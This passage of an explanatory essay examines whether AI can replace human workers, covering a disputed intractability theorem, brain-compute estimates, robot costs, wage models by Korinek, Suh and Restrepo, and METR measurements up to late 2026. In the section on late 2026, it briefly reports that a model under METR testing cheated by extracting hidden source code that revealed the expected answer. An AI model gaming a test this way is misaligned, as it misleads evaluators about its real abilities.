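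They could answer that evolution never had to solve AI-by-Learning. It had no human behaviour to copy, it took about four billion years, and its success may have taken a lot of luck. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theorem less important. If evolution produced human minds without solving AI-by-Learning, engineers may not need to solve it either. For example, they could have programs learn by trial and error instead of training them to copy people.

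Children are harder to dismiss as a counterexample, because they learn from examples of human behaviour and behave like adults after only about twenty years. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution has prepared a child's brain for the task. That is probably true, but it means that a learner with the right built-in assumptions can learn human behaviour. The obstacle is then that engineers don't know what those assumptions are.

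### Testing the decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues know that many AI systems seem impressively human. They reply that anyone who thinks a system is human-like is "not testing it critically enough", and cite tests of language, speech recognition and vision in which systems made mistakes that people don't make. Such tests are useful, especially to psychologists who want to use AI systems in place of human subjects.

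But the theorem only requires a system to do slightly better than chance, and van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to do even that, which is hard to believe. Nearly every random string of 100 letters is gibberish, so the chance of guessing a sensible reply to a question is close to zero. A chatbot that replied sensibly once in a hundred attempts would beat chance easily. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that this advantage would disappear as situations became more complicated. But to support the theorem, the advantage would have to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n, and finding some mistakes that humans wouldn't make doesn't show that it does.

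Van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared online in June 2026. Its main text relies on the earlier theorem and doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. In Radboud University's announcement of the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that "AI systems can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". This is stronger than the 2024 paper's main conclusion, which concerned the next few decades. If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, training might take so long that the difference would hardly matter. But nobody has shown that it applies, so neither claim follows from it.

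### What a sound proof would need

A sound proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, including a precise definition of "human-like", and would have to show that learning is hard for data that fits this description. The reduction would have to turn every case of the known hard problem into something that people might actually do. Guerzhoy thinks such a proof could be attempted in principle, but nobody has a description of human behaviour that is nearly precise enough.

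A hardness result also has to cover a family of problems, because any single problem has a trivial solution. If human behaviour follows one fixed pattern, and some program produces it, then a method that prints that program solves AI-by-Learning at once. This method exists even though nobody knows which program to print, and the theorem is about whether a method exists. So the description would have to include many patterns that human behaviour might follow, and the proof would have to show that no fast method can learn them all.

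Guerzhoy has found a gap in one proof, but he doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is achievable. Learning to behave like a person could still be intractable. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. They are right that a company that calls it inevitable needs more than recent improvements to support the claim, since it would have to know that its search will succeed in a realistic amount of time.

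Van Rooij and colleagues also say that companies can replace workers with AI only through an "exponential increase" in hidden workers who are badly paid and badly treated. Some AI companies do rely on such labour, but the theorem doesn't imply that it has to grow exponentially.

Even if a version of the theorem were sound, machines might still be able to replace people in many jobs, because the theorem would be about behaving like a human in every kind of situation, and an accountant's clients only want correct accounts. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Its makers gave it the rules, whereas Dr Ingenia would have had to work them out from examples of what players do. Developers can similarly give an accounting program the tax rules.

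## The physical and economic obstacles

Even if somebody finds a program that can do an accountant's job, a firm will replace her only if the program costs less than she does. The program's cost depends on how much computing power it needs and on what else people want to use the computers for. For work away from a desk, a firm also needs a robot.

### What it would take to match a brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow a system to do an accountant's thinking on that little power. A computer may need much more, depending on how many operations it takes to match a brain.

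Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, produced the estimate that most people use, after consulting more than 30 experts. He counted floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps, and relied mainly on three methods:

- Work out how much arithmetic would reproduce what the brain's cells do. For example, if 10<sup>14</sup> connections each carry one signal a second, and each signal takes ten operations to model, the total is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.
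- Take a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as part of the visual system, and scale up to the whole brain.
- Calculate a ceiling from the brain's energy use. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at body temperature. On 20 watts, a brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

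Carlsmith gives most weight to the method based on cells, and finds 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second plausible. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> is more likely than not to be enough, and sees a less than 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures.

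Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. If electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the power for an eight-hour day would cost this much:

| Operations needed per second | H100 chips | Electricity for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | $0.84 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 100 | $84 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 million | $840,000 |

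At Carlsmith's central estimate, the chip uses 35 times as much power as a brain, but its electricity costs only 84 cents a day, too little to justify keeping a human accountant instead. At 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, replacing one accountant would take 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor, so a one-gigawatt data centre could replace only one person.

These sums leave out the price of the chips and assume that the chips never wait for data. Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connection strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated anatomy at every time step.

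Someone also has to create the program, and Carlsmith's estimate doesn't cover how hard that is. Training a program usually takes far more computation than running it. One picture-recognition network took about 10<sup>19</sup> operations to train, but only about 10<sup>10</sup> to classify an image. However, a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of customers, whereas every human accountant has to learn the job separately.

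### Why robots lag behind software

To replace a plumber, a robot has to work under unfamiliar sinks. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that some things people find easy are hard for machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, attribute this to how much computation each task takes. Seeing feels effortless because a large part of the brain is devoted to it. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions, because it didn't evolve for arithmetic.

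Training data for physical work is also scarce. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of how hard plumbers grip their wrenches. Developers have to collect such data from people and robots, or use simulations that may get friction and soft materials slightly wrong. Trial and error is also riskier for robots, because a robot plumber's mistakes can flood a kitchen, while a language model can practice writing without causing physical damage.

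Each additional robot also costs money. Suppose one costs $100,000 and works 2,000 hours a year for five years. That is $10 an hour before repairs and electricity, or $20 for each hour of human work it replaces if it works half as fast as a person. Running it for three shifts a day would cut these figures by two-thirds. The same robot might therefore be too expensive for a plumber's varied work but cheap for a warehouse that never closes.

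American survey data from November 2025 to February 2026 fit this pattern. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI use was highest in information, professional services, education and finance, and lower in farming, transport and construction. This is weak evidence about robots, though, because the survey counts any use of AI in the business, including a builder's use of a chatbot to write quotes.

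### Hiring someone who is worse at everything

Even if machines could do every task better than people, firms might still hire people if there weren't enough computers. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a 2023 estimate to put the peak capacity of the economy's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. By Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, that would equal about a million brains, while the world has more than three billion workers. Companies have installed many more chips since 2023, but they would need thousands of times the 2023 capacity to match all those workers.

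Economists use comparative advantage to explain why people would still have work. Imagine that a machine is better than Ann, an accountant, at both preparing tax returns and answering calls from clients. In an hour, the machine can prepare 20 returns or answer 10 calls, while Ann can prepare one return or answer five calls.

In the time the machine spends on one call, it could prepare two tax returns, while Ann could prepare only a fifth of a return in the time she spends on one. So the firm does best if Ann answers the phone and the machine prepares returns.

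If machine time is so scarce that an hour costs $200, a call answered by machine costs $20. Ann's five calls save the firm half a machine-hour, so it would pay her up to $100 an hour. Her wage changes as the price of computing falls:

| Price of a machine-hour | Cost of a call answered by machine | Most that a firm would pay Ann for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | $100 |
| $20 | $2 | $10 |
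| $10 | $1 | $5 |
| $2 | $0.20 | $1 |

Ann has the same comparative advantage in every row, and answering calls is always her best use of time. But if she needs $5 an hour for food and rent, she can't live on her wage once a machine-hour costs less than $10. A firm can use comparative advantage to decide which work to give her, but that work may not pay enough to live on.

### Bottlenecks

People may also keep their jobs because machines can do only part of the work. Suppose a set of accounts takes nine hours of bookkeeping and a one-hour visit to the client's warehouse to count the stock. If a program does the bookkeeping in seconds, an accountant can finish about ten sets in the time that one used to take. A program a thousand times faster would barely help her further, because she would still spend an hour in each warehouse.

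If machines do a fraction f of the work instantly, each worker's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). This factor is 10 if machines do 90 per cent of the work, and 100 if they do 99 per cent.

A bottleneck can raise wages, because an hour of the accountant's work now produces a whole set of accounts instead of a tenth of one. But if clients don't want ten times as many accounts, the firm will need fewer accountants. And once a robot can count the stock, her skill at it will no longer be scarce.

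### Whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty

If there is always another task that machines can't do, production may always depend on people. Korinek and Suh model this possibility by dividing all work into tiny tasks, such as recognising an expression on a student's face, and ranking them by how much computation a machine needs for each. In their model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially.

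Automation has two opposite effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises them, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers them. In the model, labour stays scarce as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, L is the amount of labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks. From then on, a worker earns no more than an equivalent amount of capital. In Korinek and Suh's example of this case, wages start to fall when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, and then drop by about 85 per cent. People are still doing tasks that no machine can do, but there are too many people for those tasks.

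What happens in the long run depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, describes two views. If the brain's abilities are effectively unlimited, workers can keep moving to more complex tasks. If they have a limit, machines will eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh simulate both possibilities, and a mixture of the two:

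| Assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| No limit, and machines take over about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising |
| Machines reach the limit in 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Machines reach the limit in 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but an endless supply of harder ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

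Even an endless supply of human tasks might not protect wages. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formula implies that wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 per cent, wages eventually collapse, because people can't accumulate capital fast enough to keep labour scarce. The outlook is worse if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. In a simulation where such a resource accounts for a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years, even though people never run out of tasks.

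An upper limit on the complexity of human tasks seems more likely than an endless supply of more complex ones. Korinek points out that biology limits the complexity of human brains. If the simulation argument is right, no mental task that a person can do needs more computation than a simulation of that person. Someone who expects an endless supply could reject that argument, as Penrose does, or reply that technology always creates new jobs. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs combine old tasks in new ways. "Prompt engineering", for instance, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before AI.

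We can't infer from a limit when machines will reach it, because somebody still has to find the programs. The 5 and 20 years in the simulations come from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in 2023. Korinek gave business as usual and each of the two AGI scenarios a probability above 10 per cent. People might also refuse to hand over certain jobs, such as judging, which would affect wages as if machines couldn't do them.

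### Wages once machines can do all work

Restrepo, an economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes there is a limit and asks what happens after machines reach it. In his model, a finite amount of computing can do any kind of work, and the supply of computing keeps growing.

He separates bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and doing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If only people did one of the bottleneck jobs, their fixed numbers would hold back the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently because computers are more useful elsewhere.

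A worker's wage then depends on how much computing it would take to replace her, just as Ann's hour was worth half a machine-hour. People in supplementary jobs that aren't automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise replacing them would be profitable. As computing grows while the population doesn't, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo still concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Otherwise they could set up a zone without it, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. Ann's story differs because her food and rent stayed at the same price while computing got cheaper. In Restrepo's model, computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, so cheap computing makes everything else cheap too. He accepts that the argument fails if production needs other finite resources, because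 people in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them. He expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy. He adds that people own land as well as their labour, though that would be little help to someone who owns no land.

The transition could also be hard, even if wages recover. Restrepo expects people to move gradually from one task to another if computing is scarce. But if computing is plentiful and the right program for a task hasn't been found, machines may take over that task as soon as someone finds it. Wages would then drop suddenly for workers who have no other task to move to.

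### Where replacement stood in late 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much work they can do. It times skilled people on software tasks, and a system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

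The latest figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper edge of what METR could measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

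A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a machine can do 12 hours of an employee's work. As Lee points out, test tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, whereas tasks at work depend on other people and may have goals that change halfway through.

AI companies have begun to publish figures for real work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's test were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR uses skilled outsiders for comparison, and an expert who knows a project may finish up to ten times as fast, which explains part of the gap but not all of it.

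The evidence about Anthropic is more favourable to machines but harder to check. According to Naam, METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its measure of AI ability was rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that research done with AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but Imas and fellow economist Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of it. Naam says Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. Outsiders also get limited access to new models. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

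METR has also tried to measure when an AI system is cheaper than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent of improvement. METR then looked for the budget at which a person and the AI system would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system would achieve more. The budget ranged from $0 for the weakest models to $3,300 for the best, so above $3,300 a person would have achieved more than any of the models. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

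Most American businesses still don't use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17 and 20 per cent had used it in the previous two weeks. By July the share was 21.7 per cent, according to an analysis of the bureau's data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. Large firms use it more, and over a third of the largest reported using it in August, according to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*. These figures can't be compared with those from before November 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services.

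Using AI is also very different from replacing people with it. Klement's *High hopes* describes a survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69 per cent used AI but it had raised productivity by only about 0.3 per cent over three years. More than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese account of the survey. The answers date from January 2026 or earlier, before the year's strongest models appeared. Averages may also hide larger gains in some jobs. One of Klement's readers estimated that AI had made their software team 25 to 50 per cent more productive, though that is one person's impression.

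The pattern is similar among small firms. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had attended its training programme, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of those who used AI had not changed the size of their workforce because of it. About as many had added jobs as had cut them. But counting job cuts may miss much of the effect, because a firm can also use AI in place of a new hire. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes a survey in which small firms were about four times as likely to skip hiring someone as to lay someone off.

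### Obstacles that fall and obstacles that last

People who expect these obstacles to be overcome quickly can point out that the time horizon grew 1,440-fold, from 30 seconds to 12 hours, in a little over three years. In METR's cost test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. A 33-fold gap between tests and real work is about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would reach the current test level in less than two years.

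Claims that progress has stalled can also go out of date quickly. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported signs that business use of AI was levelling off or falling. Business use then rose by four percentage points between January and July 2026, as measured by the Census Bureau's new question.

People who expect the obstacles to last can reply that success at work isn't growing that fast. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's test implied, so the gap was widening. Tests tend to use work that a computer can mark, and companies may take a long time to trust machines with the rest. Companies also have to reorganise around a new technology before it helps much. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said you could see the computer age everywhere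 except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity didn't pick up clearly until the mid-1990s.

So an obstacle can last for decades even if neither logic nor physics requires it. The figures from inside AI companies should eventually show which group is right about office work. If price and technique are the main obstacles, the 9 and 16 minutes at Google and OpenAI should soon become hours. If the main obstacle is that real work is untidy, those figures could stay low for years while test scores keep rising.
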